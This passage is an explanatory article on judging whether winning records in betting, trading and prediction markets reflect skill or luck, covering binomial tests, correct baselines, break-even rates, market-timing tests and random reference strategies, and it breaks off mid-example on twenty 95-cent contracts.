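# Telling skill from luck in repeated betting and trading: random benchmarks and binomial tests

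## What does it mean to say that a winning record shows skill?

A track record is the full sequence of a person's bets, trades or forecasts, with their outcomes. Anyone thinking of backing that person or copying the bets will want to know whether a good record came from skill or from luck. This is hard to tell by looking at the record, because luck alone often produces good ones. If 1,000 people each call ten tosses of a fair coin, about 55 of them will get eight or more right.

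To judge whether a winning record shows skill, statisticians calculate how players who knew nothing useful would have done on the same bets, or simulate many such players, and see how often one of them matches the record. The mathematics comes from games of chance, and researchers now apply it to investment funds, sports bettors, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens.

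### Skill as an edge

Skill here means having an edge, which is a higher win probability or expected return than a player without information would have on the same bets. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the simplest case. Someone repeatedly tosses a coin, doubling your stake on heads and keeping it on tails. You know that the coin favours heads, and the other person does not. If heads comes up 60% of the time, you win 60% of your bets by calling heads, while a player who picks a side at random wins 50%. Your edge is ten percentage points of win probability, or an average gain of 20% of the stake per bet, since a win gains the stake and a loss loses it (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2).

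An edge in this sense depends on which bets a player makes, not on the reasoning behind them. Someone who calls heads every time out of habit would do just as well with that coin, and no one could distinguish the two players by their results alone.

The comparison has to be with the same bets because bets differ so much in difficulty. Backing strong favourites wins most of the time and backing outsiders mostly loses, whatever the bettor knows. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), a paper on prediction-market traders, likewise treats skill as persistent profit from picking the right side, given the bets the account chose to make. The baseline win rate is the share of those bets that a player without information would expect to win. It is 50% for a fair coin but harder to establish for most real bets.

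### Why profit is not enough

Profit depends on the edge, but also on chance, the size of the stakes and the direction of the whole market. *The Theory of Quantitative Trading* (Berdondini, 2022) describes an algorithm with no edge, which tossed a coin each day to decide whether to buy the Nasdaq index of US shares and, once it had bought, whether to sell. Between January 2016 and July 2017, when those shares did well, it made a profit that would have pleased many investors. According to Berdondini, another random strategy had about a 50% chance of doing as well or better.

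Sometimes a single lucky bet accounts for the whole profit. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) used simulated money to copy the trades of successful accounts on Polymarket, a large prediction market. Their 283 purchases in October 2026 cost $693 and made a profit of $44. One trade on the price of the cryptocurrency ether made $56, and without it the copies would have lost $12.

Profits on the platform as a whole are just as lopsided. Jia and Sun estimate that 69% of some 1.5 million accounts had lost money, and that the top 1% had taken 89% of all profits. A large crowd of uninformed players making risky bets would also have a few very big winners, so this concentration isn't enough to show that the top 1% are informed. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket* reports on a study by researchers at London Business School and Yale, who judged that only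 12% of the most profitable accounts had real skill.

Coming first in a contest is not a more reliable sign of skill. MacKay won a tournament in the mathematics department at York for forecasting the 2010 football World Cup, by 0.002 in the average score per match. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner needs a lead of more than 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, and MacKay concluded that the win was probably luck.

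### The impossibility of a gambling system

The comparison with an uninformed player is based on a definition of randomness that the mathematician Richard von Mises first published in 1919. Under this definition, if an endless sequence of wins and losses in a game of chance is random, no rule for choosing which rounds to bet on changes the proportion of wins, as long as the rule doesn't use the result of the round itself. *Roots of Randomness*, a study of the definition, gives examples of such rules: betting only on rounds whose number is prime, only after nine heads in a row, or only when a second, unconnected coin lands heads. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 address, von Mises called this "the practical impossibility of a gambling system" and treated it as a fact of experience that a theory of probability has to include.

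Berdondini argues that if no rule can improve the odds in a random game, a player whose rule does improve them has found some regularity in the game, and that the longer such a player continues, the harder the results become to reproduce by chance.

The principle has two limitations as a practical test. First, von Mises was writing about infinite sequences, but every track record is finite, so an uninformed player will sometimes be ahead when the record ends. Calculating probabilities solves this problem. Second, the principle covers only the choice of which rounds to bet on. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in the 1930s that some gambling strategies do not reduce to such a choice, the familiar kind being those that vary the stake. This is one reason the simplest version of the test needs bets of equal size.

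### The binomial test

The assumption being tested, called the null hypothesis, is that the player had no useful information, so each bet had only the baseline chance of winning. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as good as the one observed. A small p-value means that uninformed players would seldom do so well.

For a series of independent bets at the same baseline win rate, the binomial formula gives the p-value exactly. Write n for the number of bets, k for the number of wins in the record, p for the baseline win rate and X for the number of wins that an uninformed player would get. Then

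P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n.

C(n, i) is the number of orders in which i wins can occur among n bets. Each order has probability p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), because i bets win and the other n − i lose. The sum starts at k because the p-value covers every result at least as good as the one observed.

The chance of winning at least eight of ten fair coin tosses can be calculated by hand. Ten tosses can turn out in 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely ways. With eight wins, the two losses can fall in 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 different pairs of places. With nine wins, the one loss can fall in 10 places, and there is only one way to win all ten. That makes 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 ways out of 1,024, which gives a p-value of 5.5%. By a common convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 5% or less, so eight wins out of ten is not quite significant.

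Berdondini compares this with a record of 600 wins in 1,000 bets. The win rate is lower, at 60% instead of 80%, but the p-value is only about 1.4 in 10 billion. It is so much smaller because the spread of an uninformed player's results around the average grows more slowly than the number of bets. The usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation, which for the number of wins is √(n × p × (1 − p)). For ten tosses it is about 1.6 wins, so eight wins is 1.9 standard deviations above the expected five. For 1,000 tosses, a hundred times as many, it is only ten times as large, about 15.8 wins, so 600 wins is 6.3 standard deviations above the expected 500.

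### How large the edge is, and how strong the evidence

Eight wins out of ten suggests a large edge but is weak evidence for it, whereas 600 out of 1,000 is overwhelming evidence of a moderate edge. A confidence interval shows both the size of the edge and the strength of the evidence. It is the range of win rates that the data do not rule out at a chosen level. At the usual 95% level, it runs from about 44% to 97% for the short record and from about 57% to 63% for the long one. The short record is therefore compatible both with no edge at all and with a player who is hardly ever wrong.

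Strong evidence can also accompany a tiny edge. A player who wins 51,000 of 100,000 even bets has an edge of one percentage point, but a slightly smaller p-value than the player with 600 wins in 1,000. Whether a one-point edge is worth having depends on fees and the bookmaker's margin, which the p-value does not reflect.

Berdondini applies the distinction to the choice between two trading strategies. One has earned 10% a year on past data, but random strategies often do as well. The other has earned 1%, and random strategies almost never match it. Berdondini would discard the first and study the second, reasoning that only the second has captured something real about the market. This is sound advice about which strategy to research further, but it doesn't show that a 1% return is enough to live on.

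Mistaking a lucky win rate for the true one can ruin even a player with a real edge. MacKay describes the Kelly rule, which says that money grows fastest on even-money bets when the player stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of it each time, where p is the probability of winning. Someone who wins eight out of ten tosses and takes 80% as the true probability would therefore stake 60% of their money on each toss. If the true probability is 60%, the right stake is 20%, which makes the money grow by about 2% per bet in the long run. Staking 60% makes it shrink by about 8% per bet.

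### When the test misses a real edge

A skilled player can have a poor record. In Berdondini's figures, someone with a 60% chance of winning each toss has a 16.6% chance of being behind after ten tosses, 5.7% after 50 and 1.7% after 100. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an edge of a given size when that edge exists, and it can be very low with few bets. A player needs at least nine wins in ten tosses to reach significance at the 5% level. Someone with a true win probability of 60% gets that many only 4.6% of the time, and even someone with 80% does so only 38% of the time. Over 1,000 tosses, a player needs 527 wins, and the 60% player almost always gets them.

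A p-value above 5% in a short record does not mean that the player lacks skill. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that inference among 25 common misreadings of statistical tests.

### What a p-value is not

For anyone judging a winner, a more important misreading on Greenland and colleagues' list is that a p-value of 5.5% means a 5.5% chance that the player was merely lucky. They call this "completely backwards". The calculation assumes that chance alone was at work, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. If a caller who cannot foresee the tosses of a fair coin gets eight out of ten right, the probability that the result was luck is 100%, but the p-value is still 5.5%.

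The American Statistical Association gave the same warning in 2016, stating that p-values do not measure "the probability that the data were produced by random chance alone." *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that this mistake and related errors are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. Berdondini also makes this mistake by subtracting the probability of random success from one and calling the result the probability that the hypothesis is true.

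The probability that a winning record came from luck also depends on how common skilled players are. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) reports that 7.8% of 13,241 Polymarket accounts betting on the dates of events had profits significant at the 5% level, but estimates that only 1.4% to 3.8% had true skill in timing. Even if every skilled account was among the significant ones, about half or more of the significant accounts were lucky.

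### What the simple test takes for granted

Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind the calculation at once. A very small p-value indicates that at least one assumption is probably wrong, which may or may not be the null hypothesis. The binomial test is evidence about skill only if five conditions hold.

- The baseline win rate is known. Someone who only ever buys, in a market that rises on most days, will win most bets without any information, and a test against 50% will count the rise of the market as skill.
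- The bets are independent of one another. A player who places a hundred bets on a single toss wins or loses them all together, so that a hundred wins are, as Berdondini points out, worth no more than one.
- All the bets have the same stake and the same payoff. Where these differ, a player can win nine bets in ten and still lose money, and the number of wins is no longer a guide to the return.
- The number of bets was fixed in advance. A player who can stop whenever the record looks good has many chances to reach a low p-value, and the formula allows for only one.
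- The record is the only one examined. If the player with eight wins out of ten had first tried another method on ten other bets and got five right, then the chance that at least one of two uninformed attempts would reach eight is 10.6%, nearly double the original figure, and an outsider who never hears of the first attempt has no way to make the correction.

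## What win rate would a player without information achieve?

For most real bets, the baseline win rate is not 50%. Testing against the wrong baseline can make an uninformed player look skilled or hide real skill.

### A stock that rises 60% of the time

Berdondini gives an example in which both mistakes are possible. The price of an imaginary stock moves by one unit in each of 1,000 periods, up in 60% of them and down in 40%. Two traders each make 500 one-period trades. One only buys, and tosses a coin to decide when. The other only sells short (bets on a fall), and has information that raises the chance of winning from 40% to 50%.

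The buyer wins 300 trades and loses 200, for a profit of 100 units. The short seller wins 250, loses 250 and makes nothing. The right baseline for each is the win rate expected from trading this stock at random moments, which is 60% for buying and 40% for selling short. The buyer only matches the baseline, while the short seller beats it by 10 percentage points. If both were compared with 50%, the buyer would wrongly appear to be the better trader.

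| Trader | Wins in 500 trades | Profit | p-value against 50% | p-value against the right baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing buyer | 300 | 100 units | 4.5 in a million | 52% (baseline 60%) |
| Informed short seller | 250 | 0 | 52% | 3.8 in a million (baseline 40%) |

Berdondini's own figures are slightly lower, 48.3% for the buyer and 2.5 in a million for the short seller, because they give the chance of beating each trader, excluding ties.

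### Information without profit

Berdondini concludes that a contest judged on profit would reward the random strategy and discard the informed one. This is right about which strategy had information. A short seller without information would have expected 200 wins and 300 losses, a net loss of 100 units from betting against a rising stock. The information was worth 100 units, which only offset that expected loss. With any trading fee, the informed short seller would have lost money, however small the p-value.

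The short seller could have made money from the same information by buying in the other 500 periods instead. The 500 periods chosen for shorting contained 250 of the 400 falls, so the other 500 contained 350 rises and only 150 falls. Buying in those periods would have made 200 units, twice the random buyer's profit. Holding the stock throughout would also have made 200 units, but with money at risk for twice as long.

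### The break-even rate

Bookmakers' prices also create a gap between having an edge and making money. A common bet in American sport is on the point spread, a handicap that gives each side a roughly even chance. The bettor usually risks $110 to win $100. If w is the share of bets won, the bettor breaks even when average gains equal average losses:

100 × w = 110 × (1 − w), so w = 110 / 210 = 52.38%.

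A bet that returns a profit of φ per unit staked breaks even at a win probability of 1 / (1 + φ) (Dmochowski, 2026, *The Profit–Bias Identity in Sports Betting*). When φ is 100/110, or about 0.909, the break-even probability is about 52.4%. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) derives this figure for American football.

Someone who picks sides at random wins about 50% of spread bets, which is below the break-even rate, and loses about 4.5% of the money staked (0.5 × 0.909 − 0.5 = −0.045). *Beating the House* (Ramesh, Mostofa and colleagues, 2019) reports an average loss of about 4.4% for simulated random spread bets on American football and basketball. A bettor whose true win rate is 51% does better than chance but still loses money, because 51% is also below the break-even rate.

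A record of spread bets can be tested against both rates. Suppose a bettor wins 540 of 1,000 bets. The p-value against the 50% baseline is about 0.6%, which is strong evidence of an edge. The p-value against the break-even rate of 52.38% is about 16%, so there is only weak evidence that the edge is large enough to be profitable, even though the bettor is $3,400 ahead.

Ramesh and colleagues also simulated random moneyline bets, where the bettor picks the winning team at odds that depend on the teams. The average return was between −6.4% and 0.8%, depending on the sport. Because the range of uncertainty included zero in every sport, they took zero as the market's average return. Zero is the right standard for profit, but a range that includes zero does not show that random bettors break even. In a sport where random bettors lose 6%, a bettor who loses only 1% may well have useful information.

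In a prediction market, where a winning contract pays $1, the break-even win rate before fees equals the contract's price. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, tested a rule that bet against unlikely temperatures, priced at 10 cents or less, between 30 and 48 hours before the warmest time of day. The rule won 97.8% of 11,924 trades but still lost 0.13% before fees, because each contract cost nearly a dollar.

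### From odds to probabilities

For bets at varying odds, the baseline usually comes from the market price. A bookmaker's odds need a correction first, because the probabilities they imply add up to more than 100%. The excess is the bookmaker's margin. In an example from *How often does the best team win?* (2017), the odds for a baseball game implied probabilities of 55.9% for the Chicago Cubs and 46.1% for the Arizona Diamondbacks. Dividing each by their sum, 102%, gives 54.8% for the Cubs and 45.2% for the Diamondbacks.

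This method assumes that the margin inflates both probabilities in the same proportion. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) describes two alternatives. The power method raises the implied probabilities to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to one. Shin's method treats the margin as the bookmaker's protection against bettors with inside information.

The choice of method matters most for outsiders. Suppose the odds imply 0.90 for the favourite and 0.15 for the outsider. Simple division gives the outsider a 14.3% chance, while the power method gives it 11.4%. A bettor who wins 18 of 100 bets on such outsiders has a p-value of about 18% with simple division and about 3% with the power method.

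One way to choose is to check the corrected prices against results. Dmochowski did so for 1,139 baseball games and found no clear error. The prices were off by half a percentage point on average and by 5.8 points at the worst price level. In a sample of that size, even perfectly accurate prices could be off by 9.4 points at some level by chance. But the check was too coarse to rule out that the bookmaker overpriced the more popular side by up to 3.7 points, which is more than the edge needed to break even on a spread bet.

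### Bets at different prices

The binomial formula needs the same baseline for every bet. When the baselines differ, each bet has its own probability p_i, and for a player without information

expected number of wins = Σ p_i

variance of the number of wins = Σ p_i × (1 − p_i),

where each sum runs over all the bets. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The bets must still be independent.

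For three bets with baselines of 80%, 50% and 20%, the expected number of wins is 1.5, and the variance is 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.57. The chance of winning all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%. A binomial test that used the average baseline of 50% for each bet would give 12.5%.

For a longer record, a computer can find the exact p-value by adding one bet at a time. A player can have k wins after each new bet either by already having k and losing or by having k − 1 and winning, so the program adds the probabilities of these two cases.

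*The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019), a survey of the mathematics of such sums, includes the statistician Wassily Hoeffding's result that, for a given expected number of wins, the results are most spread out when all the probabilities are equal. Using the average baseline in an ordinary binomial test therefore makes a good record look less impressive than it is. If 50 bets have a baseline of 80% and another 50 have a baseline of 20%, the standard deviation is 4 wins, while the binomial formula gives 5. The p-value for 58 wins is about 3%, but the ordinary test gives 6.7%.

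A worse mistake is to use the maximum price as the baseline instead of the actual prices. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined 66,425 large bets on Polymarket at 35 cents or less. It found that 14% of them won and called this consistent with expectations. But 35% is the highest baseline any of these bets could have. If the average price was 20 cents, the baseline was 20%, and a 14% win rate was poor.

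In markets on military events, 52% of the bets won. That is above the highest possible baseline, so the prices cannot explain it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective treats it as a sign of possible insider trading, but accepts that a market can also be wrong without anyone having inside information. For example, prediction markets underestimated Donald Trump's chances in the 2024 election, so an unusually large number of long-odds bets won.

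### When the market price is a poor baseline

Even without a bookmaker's margin, prices can be systematically wrong. In many betting markets, outsiders win less often than their prices imply and favourites win more often, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. In these markets, someone who knows nothing about the events will beat a baseline taken from prices by always backing favourites.

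The bias is small on Polymarket as a whole. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) compared prices with results in an archive of 1.2 billion trades. On average, contracts priced below 30 cents paid out 0.2 to 0.3 cents less than they cost, and contracts priced between 80 and 90 cents paid out about one cent more.

An error of one cent matters more as the record gets longer. Over 1,000 independent purchases at about 85 cents, it adds some ten wins, which is less than one standard deviation. Over 100,000 purchases, it adds about 980 wins, or nearly nine standard deviations. An automated trader that only bought favourites would then have a very small p-value. The trader has exploited a real pattern in prices but has no information about any particular event, so whether this counts as skill depends on the null hypothesis.

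The bias also varies between topics. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades and calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved. Purchases below 10 cents lost 46% of the money spent in political markets and 13% in cryptocurrency markets. In sports they gained 18%, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be a large loss.

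In weather markets the bias can be reversed. Qiu and Qiu found that contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents six hours before the warmest time of the day won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. Suppose a trader buys 100 such contracts at an average of 85 cents and wins 80. The trader has lost money, but the average buyer at those prices would have won only about 75.

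A better baseline in such cases is the win rate of all bets at similar prices, in the same kind of market and equally long before the result. This baseline still depends on how the bets are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when every market counted equally. When they grouped related markets into events, such as all the candidates in one election, and counted every event equally, the same purchases gained 4.1%, because events with many markets had lower returns. The weight of each kind of market in the baseline therefore has to match its weight in the player's own bets, which is easier to do by simulation than by formula.

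### Calls on the direction of a market

Some track records consist of predictions without odds that could provide a baseline, such as whether shares will do better than safe government debt next month. Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, devised a test that takes the baseline from the record itself.

Let p1 be the probability that the forecaster is right in a month when shares do worse than the safe investment, and p2 the probability when they do better. A forecaster without information is equally likely to call "up" before a good month or a bad one. If that probability is q, then p2 = q and p1 = 1 − q, so p1 + p2 = 1. With useful information, the sum is greater than one.

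Henriksson and Merton compare a forecaster who always predicts that shares will do better to a stopped clock. If shares do better in 60% of months, this forecaster is right 60% of the time, and a long enough record will pass a binomial test against 50%. But the forecaster is never right in the months when shares do worse (p1 = 0) and always right in the months when they do better (p2 = 1), so the sum of p1 and p2 is still one.

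The test takes as given how many months were "down" and how many times the forecaster called "down", and calculates how often that many calls, placed at random, would match the months so well. For N months, of which D were down, and c "down" calls, the probability that exactly x of the calls are right is

C(D, x) × C(N − D, c − x) / C(N, c).

If a forecaster picks a fixed number of months at random to call "down", the number of correct calls follows the hypergeometric distribution. Suppose four of ten months were down, and a forecaster made three "down" calls, all of them right. There are 120 ways to choose three months out of ten, and in four of them all three months are down, so the p-value is 4/120, or 3.3%.

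The test also distinguishes Berdondini's two traders without giving each its own baseline. If each short sale counts as a "down" call and each period without one as an "up" call, the short seller was right in 250 of the 400 falling periods (62.5%) and 350 of the 600 rising ones (58.3%). The two rates add up to 1.21. The coin-tossing buyer bought in 300 of the 600 rising periods and stayed out in 200 of the 400 falling ones, so both rates are 50% and add up to exactly 1.

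Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, work with the overall share of correct calls. If y is the share of periods in which the market rose and z is the share of "up" calls, a forecaster without information should be right in a share

p* = y × z + (1 − y) × (1 − z)

of periods. With a market that rises 60% of the time and a forecaster who calls "up" 80% of the time, that is 0.48 + 0.08 = 56%.

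The documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library for the programming language Python, gives the rest of the calculation. If p is the actual share of correct calls in n periods, the test statistic is

S = (p − p*) / √(v − w), where

v = p* × (1 − p*) / n and

w = [(2y − 1)² × z × (1 − z) + (2z − 1)² × y × (1 − y)] / n.

The term w accounts for y and z coming from the same record. If the forecaster has no skill and the record is long, S approximately follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the forecaster in the example is right in 126 of 200 months, or 63%, S is about 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.6%.

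A binomial test against 50% would give a p-value of about 0.02%, which overstates the evidence that the forecaster has information. Testing against 60%, the success rate of always predicting a rise, would understate that evidence, with a p-value of about 21%. The forecaster does seem to have information, but an investor who followed the calls would have been right only three percentage points more often than one who always expected a rise.

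The Pesaran–Timmermann test also works with more than two kinds of call, such as "up", "down" and "no change". Calls can then be related to outcomes without being right unusually often, for instance if "no change" tends to come before a rise. The standard chi-squared test tests for any relation between calls and outcomes, whereas the Pesaran–Timmermann test counts only correct calls. Pesaran and Timmermann applied it to surveys in which British manufacturers predicted price changes and French manufacturers predicted demand.

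Both methods need the calls themselves, but investors often see only a fund's returns. Henriksson and Merton proposed a regression that estimates from returns whether the fund was more exposed to the market when the market rose than when it fell. Unlike the test on the calls, the regression depends on a model of how share prices behave.

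## How is a random reference strategy built?

The formulas above work for bets that are simply won or lost. Many track records don't fit them, because stakes vary, positions stay open for different lengths of time and every trade costs money. We can instead compare these records with random reference strategies, which are simulated strategies that copy chosen features of the real one and decide the rest by chance. The economist Alfred Cowles did this with cards in the 1930s, and a computer can now generate thousands of random versions of a record in seconds.

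Berdondini considers simulation the more precise method for financial trades. Using a formula requires forcing the trades into a standard form, which adds an error. The drawback of simulation is the computing time.

### The procedure

1. Choose a statistic that measures how good a record is, such as the number of wins, the total profit or the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns). Do this before looking at the results.
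2. Decide which features of the real record to preserve, for example the markets, the stakes and the number of trades.
3. Let a random number generator decide everything else, and calculate the statistic for the resulting record, with the same trading costs.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. Call the number of random runs m.
5. Count the runs that did at least as well as the real record. If there are b of them, the p-value is

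p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

If 30 of 999 random runs match or beat the real record, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 3.1%.

For bets of equal size at even odds, this procedure reduces to the binomial test. For the player who won eight out of ten, each random run could keep the same ten bets but choose each side by coin toss. The random player then has a 50% chance of winning each bet, whatever the outcomes were, so the number of wins follows the binomial distribution. Testing profit instead of wins gives the same result, because k wins in n bets always make a profit of 2k − n stakes.

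With ten bets there are only 1,024 ways to choose the sides, so a computer can go through them all. As before, 56 of them win at least eight bets, so the p-value is 5.5%. This count has to include ties, the choices that win exactly eight. Only 11 win more than eight, so leaving out the ties would give a p-value of 1.1%.

### Why one is added

If b of the m random runs did at least as well as the real record, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why b/m is too low. If the real player was also guessing, the real record is one more random run. Ties aside, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 records, so the probability that b or fewer random runs beat it is (b + 1)/(m + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that adding one amounts to including the real record among the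 runs. In the ten-bet example, the real record is already included, since the real choice of sides is one of the 1,024.

With b/m as the p-value, a player without information passes a test at the 5% level too often: 2/21 of the time (9.5%) with 20 random runs, and 51/1,001 (5.1%) with 1,000. The excess with 1,000 runs hardly matters for a single record, but b/m can also be exactly zero, which is a problem when there are many records. Phipson and Smyth, who work in genetics, give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 random runs each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of zero, and no correction for the number of tests can change a zero. The same would happen with 30,000 trading accounts.

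With m random runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). Nineteen runs are enough for a valid test at the 5% level, but the real record has to beat all of them. More runs increase the power of the test and make the p-value more precise. A p-value near 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 runs and about 0.2 points with 10,000. But more runs do not add information to a short record, such as one of ten bets.

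### What to preserve and what to leave to chance

The choice in step 2 determines what the test can detect. A feature of the real strategy can count as skill only if the random runs don't copy it, and then it may count even if it required no information.

| Design | Kept from the real record | Left to chance | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Markets, times and stakes | Which side to take in each trade | Did the trader pick the right side? |
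| Random entry times | Number of trades, sides and holding periods | When each trade begins | Was the timing good? |
| Shuffled signals | Number of "buy" and "sell" signals | Which period each signal belongs to | Do the signals fit the market's movements? |
| Random portfolios | Available investments, constraints and turnover | Which investments to hold | Did the manager choose well from what was on offer? |
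| Permuted price histories | The trading rule and the set of price changes | The order of the price changes | Does the rule exploit patterns in that order? |
| Outcomes drawn from prices | Every bet and its price | Whether each bet wins | Did the bets do better than their prices implied? |

#### Direction and signals

The simplest design randomizes the direction of trades. The London Business School and Yale study of Polymarket mentioned earlier classified accounts this way, reversing trades at random 10,000 times, according to crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds*. This design can mislead when one side wins more often than the other.

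Alpha Architect's *Pitfalls when assessing market timing strategies* (2019) compares a trading rule with 1,000 coin-tossing strategies. The rule buys US shares if consumer prices rose over the month and sells them otherwise. Between 1960 and 2018, it predicted the market's direction correctly in 57% of months. The best coin-tossing strategy was right in 56%, which gives the rule a p-value of about 0.1%.

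But shares rose in 62% of the months, and the rule's signal was "buy" in 88% of them. By Pesaran and Timmermann's formula, a strategy with the same share of "buy" signals but no information would be right 59% of the time on average. The rule was right less often than that, and on these rounded figures, about 95% of random shuffles of its signals would do at least as well.

Alpha Architect suggests comparing such a rule with simply buying shares and holding them. Buying and holding was right in 62% of months and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.31 for the rule. Chen and Navet, in *Failure of Genetic-Programming Induced Trading Strategies*, point out that holding is the best possible strategy in a steadily rising market and the worst possible in a steadily falling one. Compared with holding, a rule that is sometimes out of the market therefore tends to look bad when the market rises and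 good when it falls, whether or not the rule has any information. Shuffling the signals avoids this problem, because the random runs are in the market exactly as often as the real strategy.

#### Entry times

Shuffling also breaks up long holding periods. A strategy that bought once and held for 50 days becomes one that trades in and out dozens of times, so if the test includes trading costs, the random runs will incur far higher ones. Chen and Navet solve this with "lottery trading", which matches both the number of transactions and the time spent in the market.

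The program starts with a row of zeros for the days out of the market and a block of ones for the days in it. It cuts the block into as many pieces as there are holding periods and inserts the pieces at random among the zeros. Suppose a strategy was in the market for 8 of 20 days, in three separate periods. The program might cut the eight ones into pieces of 1, 3 and 4 days and place them among the 12 zeros. The number of days in the market and the number of holding periods can differ slightly from those of the real strategy.

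The program can keep the exact lengths of the real holding periods instead of cutting at random. The 12 zeros leave 13 places where a holding period can go, including the two ends, so three periods of different lengths can occupy separate places in 13 × 12 × 11 = 1,716 ways.

Chen and Navet developed the method to test genetic programming, in which a computer creates new trading rules by recombining the more successful ones. They also considered comparing those rules with randomly generated ones. But a random rule still reacts to prices and may happen to do so usefully, whereas a lottery cannot contain information.

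Zhou, Mu and colleagues (2011), in *Strategies used as spectroscopy of financial markets reveal new stylized facts*, applied random timing to the trades of the more than two million investors who traded any of 43 shares on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange in 2003. They kept the number and size of each investor's trades in each share and randomized the timing 2,000 times. On average, random timing earned more than real timing at the same number of trades, for both individuals and institutions.

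This comparison doesn't measure skill in choosing shares, because the random runs bought the same ones. An investor who picked the best share in January and held it all year would get no credit for picking it. The comparison doesn't isolate timing either, because new trading times also change the holding periods. If someone bought and sold a share within a week, the random runs might hold it for months, which is profitable in a rising market. Chen and Navet's design would prevent this.

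#### Random portfolios

For a fund manager, the important decision is usually what to hold. R-bloggers (2012) describes a method that starts with the fund's actual holdings at the beginning of the period. The computer then makes random trades within the fund's constraints, matching its turnover. The analyst compares the fund's return with the returns of many portfolios built this way. Burns, in *Random Portfolios for Evaluating Trading Strategies*, adds that these comparisons can show when a strategy did and didn't work, and that investors can use them to monitor a live portfolio.

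The random portfolios must be drawn from the investments that were available at the time. In *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008), ten random strategies traded from 2001 to 2006, but only in companies that belonged to the S&P 500 index of large US companies at the end of 2006. They earned 9.1% a year on average and easily beat the index, because companies that had done well during those years were more likely to be on the list. A fund that picked its shares without this hindsight would compare poorly with them.

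Clare, O'Sullivan and Sherman, in *Benchmarking UK Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided this problem when they tested British share funds over 1980–2011. For each fund, they built 1,000 random portfolios covering the same months. Each month, every portfolio held 30 shares drawn from that month's FTSE All-Share index. The statistic was alpha, the return left after subtracting what the fund's exposure to the market would have earned.

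The random portfolios gave each of their 30 shares the same weight, so they held more in small companies than the index did. Small companies tend to earn more, which made the random portfolios harder to beat. Of 652 funds, 14% had p-values below 5%. Clare and colleagues then also adjusted for company size and for the higher returns of shares that are cheap relative to their book value. This removed an advantage of the random portfolios, and the figure for the same funds rose to 19%.

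No random portfolio had a higher alpha than the best fund, and Clare and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00 for that fund. With 1,000 runs, it should be 1/1,001, or about 0.001. They also picked new shares for the random portfolios every month, while R-bloggers' method would have matched each fund's turnover.

#### Price histories

The last approach to trading strategies keeps the strategy fixed and randomises market prices. It works only for mechanical rules, which a computer can apply to invented prices. *The Significance of Technical Trading-Rule Profits in the Foreign Exchange Market* (Levich and Thomas, 1991) tested nine rules on futures prices for five currencies from 1976 to 1990. Six of the rules bought a currency once it had risen by a set percentage from its latest low and bet against it once it had fallen by the same percentage from its latest high. The other three compared short-term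 and long-term average prices.

Levich and Thomas shuffled the roughly 3,800 daily price changes of each currency 10,000 times. Each shuffled series had the same daily changes and the same starting and ending prices as the real one, so a trading rule could not do better on the real series just because the currency had risen overall. The null hypothesis was that the order of the changes contained no information a rule could use.

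In 31 of the 45 combinations of rule and currency, the profit on the real history was in the top 1% of the shuffled results, and in eight more it was in the top 5%. This is strong evidence that the order mattered, although the 45 results are not independent because similar rules often make the same trades.

It is less clear what the rules exploited, because shuffling destroys every pattern in the order of the changes, including trends and the tendency of calm and turbulent days to cluster. Levich and Thomas suggest simulating prices from models that preserve some of these patterns, to find out which ones matter. They also note that the profits might be a reward for risk. Some profits were also small. One rule earned 3.3% a year on the Canadian dollar, but its roughly 65 trades a year would have cost an estimated 1.6% to 2.6% in total.

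### Twenty contracts at 95 cents

Two designs can give very different p-values for the same record. Suppose a bettor without information buys 20 separate contracts at 95 cents each, and each is correctly priced, with a 95% chance of paying $1. The probability that all 20 win is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If they all win, the bettor has paid $19 and received $20, for a profit of $1.

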